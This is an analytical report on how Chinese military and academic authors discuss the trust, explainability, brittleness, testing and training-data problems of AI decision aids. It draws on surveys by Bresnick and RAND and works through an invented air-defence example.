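# Trust, explainability and failure concerns about AI decision aids in Chinese military writing

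## Who writes about AI decision aids in China, and how to read them

A decision aid is software that helps a military commander understand a situation, anticipate the enemy or compare plans, while the commander makes the decision. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's Communist Party-controlled military, wants such software as part of intelligentization (智能化), its term for building AI into its forces after earlier mechanization and informatization. In 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization. But Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. So outsiders have to rely on a large open literature of newspaper columns and journal articles, in which Chinese officers, engineers and academics explain why they want AI in command and why it may fail them.

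Speed is a common reason for wanting AI decision aids. A page of military commentary in PLA Daily (2021) listed how long one cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting took in recent wars: about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours over Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and nearly real time for the armed drones over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The commentary concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look dull and slow. These wars differ too much to form a proper trend, but the worry about slow decisions is understandable.

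### From an air-raid warning to a choice of plan

In this invented example, an air-defence headquarters on a coast receives a warning at 2.40 in the morning. Two ground radars and a patrol aircraft report contacts over the sea. The decision aid works out which reports refer to the same object and merges 31 of them into 12 tracks, each with a position, height and speed. A neural network, a model trained on recorded examples, then labels eight tracks as bombers and four as fighters, and estimates an 82 percent probability that they are heading for the airfield. Other software drafts responses, simulates each one and ranks them. Plan A commits most of the missiles to the airfield. Plan B splits them between the airfield and the port and keeps a reserve. The commander has four minutes to accept one of the plans, change it or reject both.

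The ranking may be easy to follow. Suppose the aid scores each plan by adding 0.7 times the share of runways likely to survive to 0.3 times the share of missiles left afterwards. Plan A saves 90 percent of the runways and leaves 20 percent of the missiles, so it scores 0.69. Plan B saves 60 percent of the runways and leaves 50 percent of the missiles, so it scores 0.57. A commander who expects a second raid can see that the formula gives missiles too little weight. If she changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, Plan B wins by 0.54 to 0.48. Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* that traditional methods of this kind are simple and show every step of the derivation, but depend heavily on assumptions and expert judgment and suit static conditions. They find that methods that search through many possible plans are fast and can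 respect constraints, but have trouble with uncertain factors.

The network produced the figure of 82 percent by passing radar measurements through layers of numerical weights, perhaps millions of them, and nobody at the headquarters can tell from those weights why it gave that figure. A model is called a black box when people can see its outputs but not the reasons for them. Explainability (可解释性) is the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output. A useful explanation here might show that the label "bomber" was based on speed and the strength of the radar echo. The commander would want to know that, because a decoy can imitate both.

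Suppose the network was trained on exercises in which the attackers used no decoys or jamming, but tonight's attackers use both. It may mislabel half the tracks. This sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from training is called brittleness. The screen may not show it, because the same weights produce both the 82 percent and the wrong labels.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the task warrants. If the aid identified aircraft correctly in nine rehearsals out of ten without jamming, but only five out of ten with it, the commander should rely on it when there is no jamming and look for other evidence tonight. She can trust it too much or too little. If a patrol boat radios that the "bombers" overhead are small drones and she still orders Plan A because it is at the top of the list, she shows automation bias, which means accepting a machine's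 advice when other evidence should have led her to reject it. If she remembers one false alarm last month and overrules the aid on a hunch, although its identifications over the year have been at least as good as hers, she shows algorithm aversion. The outcome of a single night cannot show whether she trusted the aid correctly, because an airfield can be lost despite good advice or saved despite bad advice. Judging that would take a record of many comparable cases, and an army that seldom fights has few of them.

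### The authors and their outlets

Bresnick, a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, grouped 59 Chinese journal articles by author affiliation. The articles date from 2020 to 2022 and discuss obstacles to military AI. People at the PLA or its universities and academies wrote 20 of them, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

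The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which trains the PLA's engineers and scientists, is the most common affiliation among the military authors. It is easily confused with the National Defense University, which educates senior officers and runs large wargames. The industrial authors include staff of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), the state company that supplies much of the PLA's command electronics. CETC's data link laboratory is among the most frequent affiliations in Bresnick's count. Some authors work at civilian universities that do defence work, such as Tsinghua, whose Laboratory for High Technology contributed an article on the limits of military AI. A CETC engineer probably knows more than a law professor about how a command system behaves in testing, and a military academy instructor probably knows more about how a staff uses it in practice, but none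 of the three necessarily knows what the PLA has in service.

Their outlets differ in authority. PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. Metcalf (2022) notes in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* that such newspapers have an implicit authority because the Party vets them and they circulate throughout the PLA. Still, not every column is policy. Metcalf describes a 2021 PLA Daily feature in which one contributor expected machines to do nearly all the fighting and another rejected the idea. The feature left the question for readers to work on.

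The journals are written mainly for specialists. *National Defense Technology* (国防科技), which carried nine of the 59 articles, more than any other journal, is usually attributed to the National University of Defense Technology. *Command Information System and Technology* is usually attributed to CETC's 28th Research Institute in Nanjing, which develops command systems. The *Journal of the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology* is named after its parent academy, which also belongs to CETC. Such sponsorship is not very firmly documented in English. Bresnick identified the journals' sponsors from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia, and on that basis found that the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies managed the publications that carried more than three-quarters of the articles he studied.

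### Deep Green and AlphaGo

The PLA's early AI initiatives date to the 1980s and 1990s, according to a text from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense. Their aim was to apply expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists, to the study of military operations. Later Chinese writers on decision aids paid close attention to Deep Green, a system for which the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals in 2007. According to Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield* (2007), a commander would sketch and speak an option, and the software would fill in the details, evaluate it and develop alternatives. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess* (2008) explained that the system would keep planning ahead during an operation, so that the commander had options ready before needing them. It would also help officers recognise a failing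 plan and prompt them to decide at key moments, according to AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*.

Engineers at the National University of Defense Technology were studying Deep Green well before the AI boom. In *A Study on Impact of "Deep Green" on Command and Control*, Zhou, Huang and Huang (2013) reviewed its architecture and key technology. They considered it novel because it put simulation inside a command system to support ongoing operations.

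Two Go matches turned a specialist interest into a general one. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, China's best player, at Wuzhen. Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the first match led to high-level PLA seminars and symposiums, and that PLA strategists took it as proof that AI could manage the kind of analysis and strategy that war demands. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, spoke of a coming military revolution. Some PLA thinkers expected combat to become so fast that a human in the decision loop would be a liability.

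War differs from Go in ways that clearly weaken the analogy. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules fix what every move does, and a computer can play against itself as often as its programmers like. AlphaGo learned from expert games and from playing itself. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, often through reports that the enemy has tried to falsify, and cannot replay the war to learn from it. Kania, too, called AlphaGo "narrow" AI, a system for one task, though she expected its techniques to spread.

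Guo, He and colleagues (2016) at the National Defense University submitted *Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system* in June 2016, three months after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo. They examined the shortcomings of systems such as Deep Green and identified cognition as the bottleneck, because machines had become good at moving information but remained poor at understanding, reasoning and deciding. They saw deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, as both an opportunity and a challenge. They then applied it to data from the university's wargames to judge how threatening a force was and which side held the advantage, and they presented the result as preliminary. That caution was sensible because wargame data come from officers playing under the rules of a simulation. A network that reproduces such judgments has learned something about the wargame, but its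 value in combat remains open.

One of these authors, Major General Hu Xiaofeng, was chief designer of the university's strategic and campaign wargaming system, according to the text from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense. In a 2017 review of wargaming, he and his colleagues traced its difficulties to two tasks, understanding the battlefield situation and deciding correctly what to do next, before turning to the opportunities that AlphaGo might open. Hu's reservations came from learning which tasks were hard while building such systems, not from scepticism about AI in command.

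Zhang and Cao (2018), also from the National Defense University, instead opened *Military Intelligent Decision Support Systems Based on Deep Learning* with AlphaGo's success and presented deep learning as a new approach to military decision support. Public unease also appeared early. In June 2017, days after Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo, Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology asked in China Daily's *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (2017) how to deal with the security problems that misuse of AI in defence might cause.

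### Criticism in the form of reports and recommendations

A Chinese officer who thinks a PLA system is unreliable has good reasons not to write so plainly. Details of the system may be a state secret, and saying what the PLA ought to do can intrude on the Party's right to make policy. Metcalf describes a common workaround, in which a PLA researcher who is worried about, say, who bears responsibility for an autonomous weapon's mistake summarises Western scholars who share the worry. The researcher can then publish the concern without recommending anything. Metcalf's example is a PLA-funded article on autonomous weapons by scientists at the National University of Defense Technology, which cites only publications from outside China.

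The same habit appears in Bresnick's evidence. He repeatedly cites an article by Zeng Zilin in *National Defense Technology* for its discussion of opaque models, weak robustness and inputs that an enemy has altered to fool a network. According to its title, the article is a study of how the American military is adopting AI. The Chinese title ends with 启示, roughly "lessons", which in this kind of article usually introduces advice for China drawn from a foreign case. He also cites an article in *Command Information System and Technology* on the danger of unexplainable algorithms in nuclear command, and its stated subject is American and Russian nuclear forces.

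A recommendation can also be an indirect criticism. An author who urges research on target recognition under jamming may be admitting that present systems fail when jammed. Bresnick reads recommendations this way because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. The reading is reasonable, but a recommendation is weaker evidence than a defect the author names. An institute that builds command software also recommends research because it wants the contract, and an engineer in any country could give the advice "improve robustness" about any neural network.

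Plain criticism does get published. The Tsinghua authors wrote in *National Defense Technology* that, compared with other military powers, "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy". Bresnick thinks they may have overstated the case, but an editor at a defence journal was still willing to print it.

When officers, engineers and academics all raise the same worry, that is good evidence that Chinese specialists know about the problem and consider it fit for discussion, but poor evidence about the PLA's equipment. Authors outside the PLA may have no access to its systems, and those inside may not know of the newest ones or may not be allowed to discuss them. Bresnick does not claim that the authors he studies have any influence. A worry's absence from the literature is even harder to interpret, because authors censor themselves and the state can remove whole publications. Bresnick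 takes the articles seriously mainly because they are written for domestic experts and so are unlikely to be meant to deceive foreigners.

There is little independent evidence to check the articles against. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a commission of the US Congress that there was little open information on the AI systems the PLA has fielded, and that command software is especially hard to track because satellites cannot photograph it. He thought China would probably use AI to help draft tactical and operational plans, an idea Chinese experts call a "command brain". Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, finds that PLA researchers still see AI-enabled command as a distant prospect, and thinks outsiders cannot measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. She suggests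 watching civilian decision-making software in China as a proxy. That could show what Chinese firms are able to build, but it would reveal little about whether PLA commanders trust it.

Translation adds uncertainty. The word 安全 means both safety and security. In the air-raid example, a Chinese author could use it both for an aid mistaking an airliner for a bomber (a safety problem) and for an intruder altering the aid's tracks (a security problem). Bresnick chose the English word from context, so any count of Chinese "safety" concerns partly reflects a translator's decisions. 可解释性 likewise covers both interpretability and explainability. Some English-speaking researchers call a model interpretable if a person can follow its workings directly, and speak of explanation when a separate method accounts for an output afterwards. "Intelligence" is also ambiguous. In the Tsinghua paper, "military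 intelligence" means military AI (智能), not spying (情报), while another article in Bresnick's notes has both Chinese words in its title, which is translated as a study of "Intelligent Intelligence Means".

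## Two surveys of Chinese articles: unreliable systems and weak testing

Two American surveys give a better idea than any single article of which worries recur in Chinese military writing. Bresnick's study covers articles from 2020 to 2022. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at the research organization RAND (2026), covers January 2024 to July 2025. Both surveys found Chinese specialists who doubt that present AI would work reliably in war. The surveys differ on escalation, the growth of a crisis or war beyond what either side intended. Most of the authors Bresnick cites think AI could make escalation harder to control, while the RAND team found little written about it.

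### How Bresnick chose his articles

Bresnick searched a 30 March 2023 snapshot of China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a database of Chinese journals. He looked for titles and abstracts that paired "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability" with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", or that paired "weapon" with "artificial intelligence". Strategic stability usually means a situation in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first. He read every title and abstract to remove irrelevant papers, then read the remaining 130 articles in full. Nearly all his evidence comes from the 59 that discuss barriers to military AI.

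None of his search terms means command, planning or decision, so an article about software that ranks plans could enter the sample only if its title or abstract also mentioned weapons or deterrence. Many of the articles he cites are therefore about equipment, such as naval guns, missile seekers, helicopters and armoured vehicles. The Chinese printed beside "nuclear weapons" in his list of terms is the word for deterrence, apparently by mistake. If he searched with that word, he had no separate nuclear term, although the general Chinese word for weapon would have found many of the same papers.

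Bresnick reports barriers in seven areas: trustworthy AI, data, network security, sensors, communications, standards, and testing. Most of the Chinese authors he surveyed thought the United States was ahead in military AI, but they still favoured building such systems. He left out what the articles say about operational concepts and the workforce, so they may have discussed subjects he does not cover, such as officers' skills.

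### Reliability, predictability and brittleness

Bresnick sorts the complaints about trust under six headings and gives examples of each.

| Heading | Examples | What the Chinese authors object to |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Machine-learning models are black boxes, which makes them less trustworthy and risky in nuclear command |
| Predictability | 4 | People cannot foresee what the models will do, so accidents become likelier |
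| Reliability | 3 | AI still fails too often for many military uses |
| Robustness and security | 2 | Systems are vulnerable, and altered inputs can deceive them |
| Controllability | 2 | People may be unable to keep full control |
| Bias | 1 | Models may err systematically, especially in recognising images |

These figures do not measure how common each complaint is. The 20 examples come from only 18 articles. Zeng Zilin's study of American military AI supports five of them, and an article by Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang on arms control for lethal autonomous weapons supports four. The black-box problem appears under both explainability and predictability. All 20 are general judgments, and none gives the failure rate of a particular Chinese system.

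Reliability is how often a system does its job under stated conditions. Bresnick cites three articles for the view that AI's reliability is still seriously limited and that this could hinder military use. They cover international law on autonomous weapons, strategic stability, and military communications networks. In an article on the American military's use of AI, Sun Haiyong (2022) argued that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely.

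An unreliable system can still be predictable. If the air-defence aid always mistakes one kind of decoy for a bomber, staff who know about the flaw can work around it. An aid that makes the mistake only in some unknown mix of weather and radar settings is harder to use, even if it errs less often. Niu and Wang wrote that autonomous weapons are hard to predict and explain because they depend on fuzzy logic, neural networks and deep learning. Fuzzy logic, which reasons with degrees such as "fairly fast", is a less clear example, since an engineer can usually read its rules one by one. Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin (2020), writing about AI and nuclear weapons, expected poor predictability to increase the risk of accidents and mistakes.

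The complaint about robustness is largely a complaint about brittleness. Zeng and the Tsinghua authors, Xue Ying and Fang Chao, doubted that AI systems could cope with the uncertainties of a battlefield or with changes in their surroundings. Zeng traced part of the problem to training, because a neural network that has learned from too few examples generalises badly. (Chinese complaints about military data have a section of their own below.)

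An average test score can hide the weakness. Suppose testers run the air-defence aid through 100 simulated raids, 95 at high altitude and five at low altitude. It identifies the aircraft in every high raid and in none of the low ones, so it scores 95 percent. If half the raids in a war come in low, its score falls to 50 percent. An enemy who discovers the flaw will fly low every time, and the score will fall to zero. Brittleness is therefore a worse problem in war than in most civilian work, where nobody chooses conditions to make the system fail.

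Similar doubts appeared outside the weapons literature, in *Research on Innovation Path of Artificial Intelligence Technology Based on Comparative Analysis* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2020), two of whose four authors have the same names as the Tsinghua pair. The paper named flexibility, explainability, robustness and security as weak points of AI in both the economy and defence. It nevertheless recommended, as a first step, putting the results of civilian research directly to military use. This risks brittleness, because a model trained on civilian conditions will face very different ones in war.

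These judgments are several years old. Some writers in Bresnick's survey also said that AI could not reason on its own or grasp abstract concepts, and newer models have made at least part of that claim outdated. Their complaints also don't all apply equally to weapons and decision aids. Losing control of the machine is a smaller worry with a decision aid, but poor recognition matters just as much. An autonomous weapon that mislabels a target may fire before anyone can correct it, while a commander using a decision aid has a chance to catch the same error if she has time and another source of information.

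### The limits of testing

The writers in Bresnick's survey generally agree that testing is essential for trust in military AI, but several doubt that China can do enough of it. Niu and Wang argued that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, because future wars are too complex and uncertain. They added that the tests themselves may be dangerous.

The situations the air-defence aid could face multiply quickly. For example, six kinds of weather, five kinds of jamming, four kinds of decoy, eight types of aircraft, three states of the radar network and ten sizes of raid make 28,800 combinations. Running each one 30 times would take 864,000 simulated raids, or 600 days of continuous work at a minute per raid. Testers can run a sample instead, but a good average over the sample may conceal the few combinations in which the aid fails badly. The list also leaves out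 any trick the enemy has not yet used.

Even 30 clean trials of one combination prove less than they seem to. Let *p* be the chance that the aid fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

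*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 trials, *p* is 0.095. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It gives 10 percent for 30 trials. An aid that fails in one raid out of ten would have about a 4 percent chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. For an aid that fails in one raid out of 20, the chance is about 21 percent. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, the testers need about 300 trials without a failure, and for 0.1 percent they need about 3,000. A single failure in 30 trials raises the upper limit to about 15 percent.

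The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Thirty replays of one recorded raid, with a little radar noise added each time, are much closer to one trial than to 30. Thirty trials without jamming do not measure performance under jamming.

Running many trials is expensive. An air-defence unit needs aircraft, jammers and crews for live trials. Some of the Chinese authors Bresnick reviewed complain about the cost of test experiments, and Li Bo-xia and colleagues (2022) described simulation, the usual substitute for live trials, as slow and expensive too. A commander who hears that an aid "passed its tests" should therefore ask how many trials there were and under what conditions.

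Without common standards, test results are hard to compare. Suppose one institute counts an identification as correct when the aid says "bomber", while another requires the exact type of bomber. The first may report 95 percent accuracy and the second 80 percent for the same software. Xu Chenhua (2020), in an article on standards for intelligent weapons, considered their standardization to be at an early stage. In an article on seekers, the sensors that guide missiles to their targets, Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou (2020) proposed standard datasets for AI-enabled missiles, so that different designs would be tested on the same problems.

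Xue and Fang found it hard to evaluate how intelligent a system is, and thought people would not trust a system whose level of intelligence they could not verify. A common dataset would not remove this difficulty, which is greatest when a decision aid recommends plans. Testers can check the label "bomber" against the aircraft that actually flew, but they can't check a recommendation to choose Plan A in the same way, because nobody learns how Plan B would have turned out. They can simulate both plans, but the results also depend on the simulation's assumptions about the enemy.

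Components that pass their own tests may still fail when connected. Suppose a data link is allowed to deliver radar reports up to five seconds late, while the software that merges them is designed for delays of no more than two seconds. Both pass their tests. If a report on an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second arrives four seconds late, the reported position will be a kilometre from where the software places the aircraft. The software may then create a second track, showing the commander two aircraft where there is one, although both products met their specifications. A shared standard for delay could have exposed the mismatch before anyone connected them.

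Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang (2021) wanted everyone involved, from device makers to network suppliers and end users, to test their products rigorously before linking them. Others in Bresnick's sample thought testing whole systems would help with integration. Guo Yong-jin and Ju Hong-bin (2020), writing about unmanned equipment at sea, complained that development was happening in "scattered and chaotic conditions".

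Bresnick notes that the articles give more detail on how to build a testing regime than on the faults of the present one. He does not say how many trials a PLA command system must pass before a unit receives it.

### RAND's survey

Wang and colleagues published their study on 4 March 2026. They started with a set of relevant journals and expanded it to 16 as they read. Some belong to PLA-affiliated organizations, and the rest are AI or defence journals in which PLA researchers often publish. The team also reviewed papers by staff of the College of Intelligence Science at the National University of Defense Technology, and searched PLA Daily and China Central Television for statements about AI.

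Wang and colleagues count more than 100 articles, but according to their description of the method, that total includes news and commentary. They could read only the abstracts of some journal articles, because the full text was not online. That weakens any finding that the articles don't discuss a subject, because engineers tend to put the promised improvement in the abstract and their reservations near the end of the paper. The team also could not reliably tell influential articles from obscure ones, since the articles were too new for citation counts to mean much.

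Most of the research they found aims to improve the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Some of it concerns decision aids, including software for planning fires, deploying forces and commanding air combat. They found only conceptual discussion of speeding up the decision cycle as a whole, and no evidence of results in use. Reports about logistics were more concrete, with several PLA units describing how they used AI to manage warehouses.

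The team groups the Chinese authors' worries under three headings: scarce data and inadequate algorithms, commanders' lack of AI knowledge, and new vulnerabilities. Testing is not a separate heading, though the team cites a 2025 design for a platform that would combine equipment test data from different sources. The team also reports that some Chinese scholars expect AI to make errors unlike a person's, which users may miss because such errors are hard to imagine. Test designers may miss them for the same reason, since they mostly write trials for failures they can think of.

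Wang and colleagues found little about several risks that Western specialists often discuss: escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, political instability, and uncontrolled AI agency, in which a system acts on its own in ways that people cannot stop. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks, may not appreciate them, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilian experts. The team could not tell which of these reasons was correct.

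They also found no article specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", meaning that its output conforms to the Party's requirements. This surprised them, because other parts of the Chinese government had been regulating AI-generated content, including material that defames the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may assume that any AI it uses already meets political requirements. They leave it to future research to determine whether that assumption would hold for a particular model.

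### Why the surveys differ on escalation

The two surveys drew on different literature. Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which appear mainly in discussions of how wars start and grow. He sorts his 59 articles into seven categories, one of which is studies of AI's effect on strategic stability. The RAND list consists largely of technical journals such as *Acta Armamentarii*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. An engineer writing about missile trajectories for one of these has little reason to discuss how a crisis might spread. None of the seven journals that appear most often in Bresnick's sample is on the RAND list. The most frequent of them, *National Defense Technology*, is a different publication from the similarly named *Journal of National University of Defense Technology*, which the RAND team read.

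Different samples can produce this result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that in both periods 60 percent of articles in international relations journals mention escalation, but only 5 percent of articles in engineering journals do. About a third of the articles will mention escalation in a survey that draws equally from both groups, compared with 5 percent in a survey of engineering journals alone.

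Chinese writers who worry about escalation are often thinking of weapons. Huang (2020), in *Intelligent Weapons*, argued that these weapons would intensify nuclear arms races and make nuclear crises harder to manage. He also thought that a state losing an intelligentized war might turn to tactical nuclear weapons. Huang taught at a civilian university in Guangzhou, and Bresnick cites his article. American discussion covers a wider range of causes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists machine miscalculation, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of human checks on escalation. Decision aids could contribute to all of these, for example by giving a commander a wrong warning and too little time to question it.

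Bresnick's sample was not unanimous either. Jia and Wang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on War*, concluded that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers and leaves stability based on nuclear deterrence unaffected. They thought it would help preserve a fragile balance. One reviewer of Bresnick's study also pointed out that Chinese defence analysts rarely discuss a cyberattack escalating into armed conflict, and that an author who did so might be repeating an American argument. A Chinese article that mentions escalation therefore may not reflect a worry that began in China.

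The division between military and civilian authors explains only part of the difference. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, whom Bresnick identifies as PLA affiliates, warned in 2022 that relying too much on AI systems could lead to unintended escalation or automation bias. They published in *Foreign Affairs Review*, which is not on the RAND list. Even within the RAND material, researchers from the National University of Defense Technology argued in 2024 that AI weapons could lower the threshold for military action abroad by a "hegemonic country". Wang and colleagues discuss that warning as part of enemies' adoption of AI, although it also concerns how wars begin.

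The subject still appeared in Chinese journals after 2022. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025), who both work at universities in Shanghai, criticised the United States for extending military AI from conventional to nuclear weapons. Their article was published in *Global Review* during the period the RAND team covered. Bresnick also cites this journal, but it is not on the RAND list.

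Official spokesmen also raise the loss of control. On 11 March 2026, a week after the RAND study came out, China's Ministry of National Defense (2026) warned in *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* against giving AI too much influence over decisions in war. The spokesman was answering a question about American use of AI, so his statement is better evidence of Beijing's public position than of research inside the PLA.

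PLA authors may still have become less willing to write about escalation, or less interested in it. Checking this would require repeating Bresnick's search for 2024 and 2025, or reading the RAND team's 16 journals for 2020 to 2022, and counting the PLA authors separately, a comparison neither team made.

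## Too little combat data: a 2022 paper in a state electronics group's journal

Both surveys also report a shortage of data. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so its engineers have almost no combat records to train a model on. Li Bo-xia, Hang Feng, Li Qi-feng and Zheng Ming-xin discussed the problem in *Research on the Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Military Field*, published in March 2022 in the *Journal of the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology*, a CETC journal. Bresnick cites this article more often than any other in his discussion of training data. Its Chinese title ends with 思考, "reflections", which suggests a general discussion rather than an experimental report.

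In Bresnick's account, Li and colleagues begin by arguing that the PLA's lack of wars leaves it without the combat data it needs to train intelligent weapons. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may work differently in a war. Simulation takes a lot of time and money. Even a new war would not solve the problem, because the complexity of modern combat, the fog of war and enemy deception make it hard to label battle data credibly.

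A label is the answer recorded as correct for a training example, such as "decoy" for a particular radar track. Suppose staff label 1,000 tracks after a real raid and mistake 50 decoys for bombers. A model that classifies every track correctly will score 95 percent against those labels, while a model that repeats the staff's 50 errors will score 100 percent. Engineers who choose the model with the higher score will therefore choose the less accurate one.

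Exercises and battles therefore have opposite faults as sources of data. The controllers of an exercise know which aircraft were decoys because they sent them up, but the conditions are mild. Battle conditions are realistic, but staff may be able to confirm an aircraft's type only if somebody filmed it or found the wreck.

Other Chinese authors made similar complaints. Li Longmei and Jia Zhenzhen (2022), writing about electromagnetic equipment, also found exercises too mild and expected conditions in future battles to differ considerably from those in training. Leng Xinyu (2022) noted that military AI systems generate much less data than civilian technology. Zhang Guyue (2021), in an article on the laws of war, doubted that data could give an AI weapon combat experience at all.

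Some Chinese exercises do include deception. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) opens with a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground, where the Blue Force, which plays the enemy, fired on what it took for the Red Force's artillery. The strike seemed to succeed, but it was a trap. One such exercise does not refute Li and colleagues' complaint about scale and intensity. Still, an engineer would learn more from recordings of it than from recordings of another routine firing.

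The lack of a war matters more for some functions of a decision aid than for others. To train software that identifies aircraft, engineers can use radar recordings of real foreign aircraft that fly near China in peacetime. Software that ranks plans has to predict how an enemy commander would react to losing an airfield, for example, and those recordings contain very little about that. The data shortage is probably worst for ranking plans, the function closest to the commander's own job.

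### Why a good exercise score can mislead

An average score can hide a weakness against deception just as it hid the air-defence aid's weakness against low-flying raids. Suppose the aid judges 98 percent of standard attacks correctly, but only 40 percent of attacks that use decoys and jamming. If *s* is the share of standard attacks, its overall score in percent is

98*s* + 40(1 − *s*)

The aid scores 92.2 percent (88.2 + 4) in exercises, where 90 percent of the attacks are standard and 10 percent are deceptive. The same software scores 63.2 percent (39.2 + 24) in the war, where 40 percent are standard and 60 percent are deceptive.

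The mix of attacks in exercises also affects what engineers choose to improve. Suppose they have money for only one of two upgrades. One would raise accuracy on standard attacks from 98 to 99 percent, and the other would raise accuracy on deceptive attacks from 40 to 48 percent.

| Version | Score on the exercise mix | Score on the wartime mix |
|---|---|---|
| Present aid | 92.2% | 63.2% |
| Better on standard attacks | 93.1% | 63.6% |
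| Better on deceptive attacks | 93.0% | 68.0% |

Engineers who go by the exercise score will buy the first upgrade, and lose more than four points in the war.

The estimate of the aid's accuracy on deceptive attacks is also uncertain because the exercises include so few of them. In a set of 500 exercise attacks, only 50 would be deceptive, and the aid would judge 20 of those correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy would be about 26 to 55 percent. Even if the engineers knew the wartime mix exactly, the wartime score could be between about 55 and 72 percent.

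Developers could give deceptive attacks more weight in training and scoring without new data. But they would have to guess the right weight, because the enemy decides how often to use deception.

### Paper records, and gaps in the air and under the sea

Part of the shortage comes from poor record-keeping rather than from peace. Qian Guixin and Sheng Da (2020), of the Dalian Naval Academy, wrote about using AI in naval gunnery. According to Bresnick, they explained that the military records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises them. This introduces errors and makes the data hard to share, so other parts of the military cannot train their own systems on them. For example, a ship's crew might fire 60 rounds and write the range, the wind and the distance of each miss in a logbook that an engineer in another fleet cannot use.

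Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang complained that the PLA keeps poor track of its data, so its own organisations and its suppliers may not know what exists. Other authors in Bresnick's sample said that most equipment collects and processes information on a single platform, such as one aircraft or ship, and often cannot send it to a data centre in real time. Qian and Sheng work at a school for naval officers and may well have seen the logbooks themselves, but a 2020 article on gunnery is weak evidence of how the whole PLA keeps its records, especially now.

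A military can fix bad records without going to war, but scanning them is only the first step. If one fleet measures a miss from the centre of the target and another measures it from the bow, merging their records will introduce errors even if both fleets measured correctly. Some of the Chinese researchers cited by Wang and colleagues therefore want different systems to measure things in the same way.

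The complaints continued after 2022. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 article on the scarcity and poor integration of real-world data, and work on two kinds of operation with particularly wide gaps. For underwater operations, Ling (2024) blamed limited sensors and a lack of environmental datasets. Temperature, salinity and depth all bend the path of sound in water, so recordings from one sea in winter may be a poor guide to another in summer. Xian and colleagues (2025) worried about data for complex air combat. Pilots can practise fights between many aircraft, but they do not fire live missiles at each other or reveal every jamming technique they would use in a war.

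The United States has data problems too. Bresnick notes that the Pentagon acknowledges difficulties in using data for war in its AI strategy, and that both armed forces seem to struggle to manage and exploit the data they have. He did not compare the two systematically, but he thinks trouble in collecting and using military data may be especially relevant to China. American forces have fought more than Chinese forces since 1979, but mostly against opponents with weak air forces and little jamming, so their experience provides less data for a war with China than one would expect from the number of campaigns.

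### Making do with little data

Chinese authors propose both collecting more data and making do with less. Qian and Sheng favoured working with commercial data-processing firms, which they expected to cut costs and improve the quality of training data. Li and colleagues wanted methods that need fewer labelled examples, which they thought could overcome the limits of the existing data. The main proposals all have merit, but each relies on an assumption that an enemy can invalidate.

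Synthetic data are examples generated by software. Yong, Li and Dong (2025), whom Wang and colleagues cite, are among those who would use them to supplement small real datasets. A simulator can produce 100,000 raids, all correctly labeled because its operators decide which tracks are decoys. But the raids contain only what the designers thought of. If they assume that a decoy returns a radar echo 20 percent weaker than a bomber's, the network will learn to rely on that difference. It will then mistake an enemy decoy with a stronger echo for a bomber, however many raids the simulator produces. To correct the simulated echo, the designers would need measurements of the real decoy, which is the kind of data they lack.

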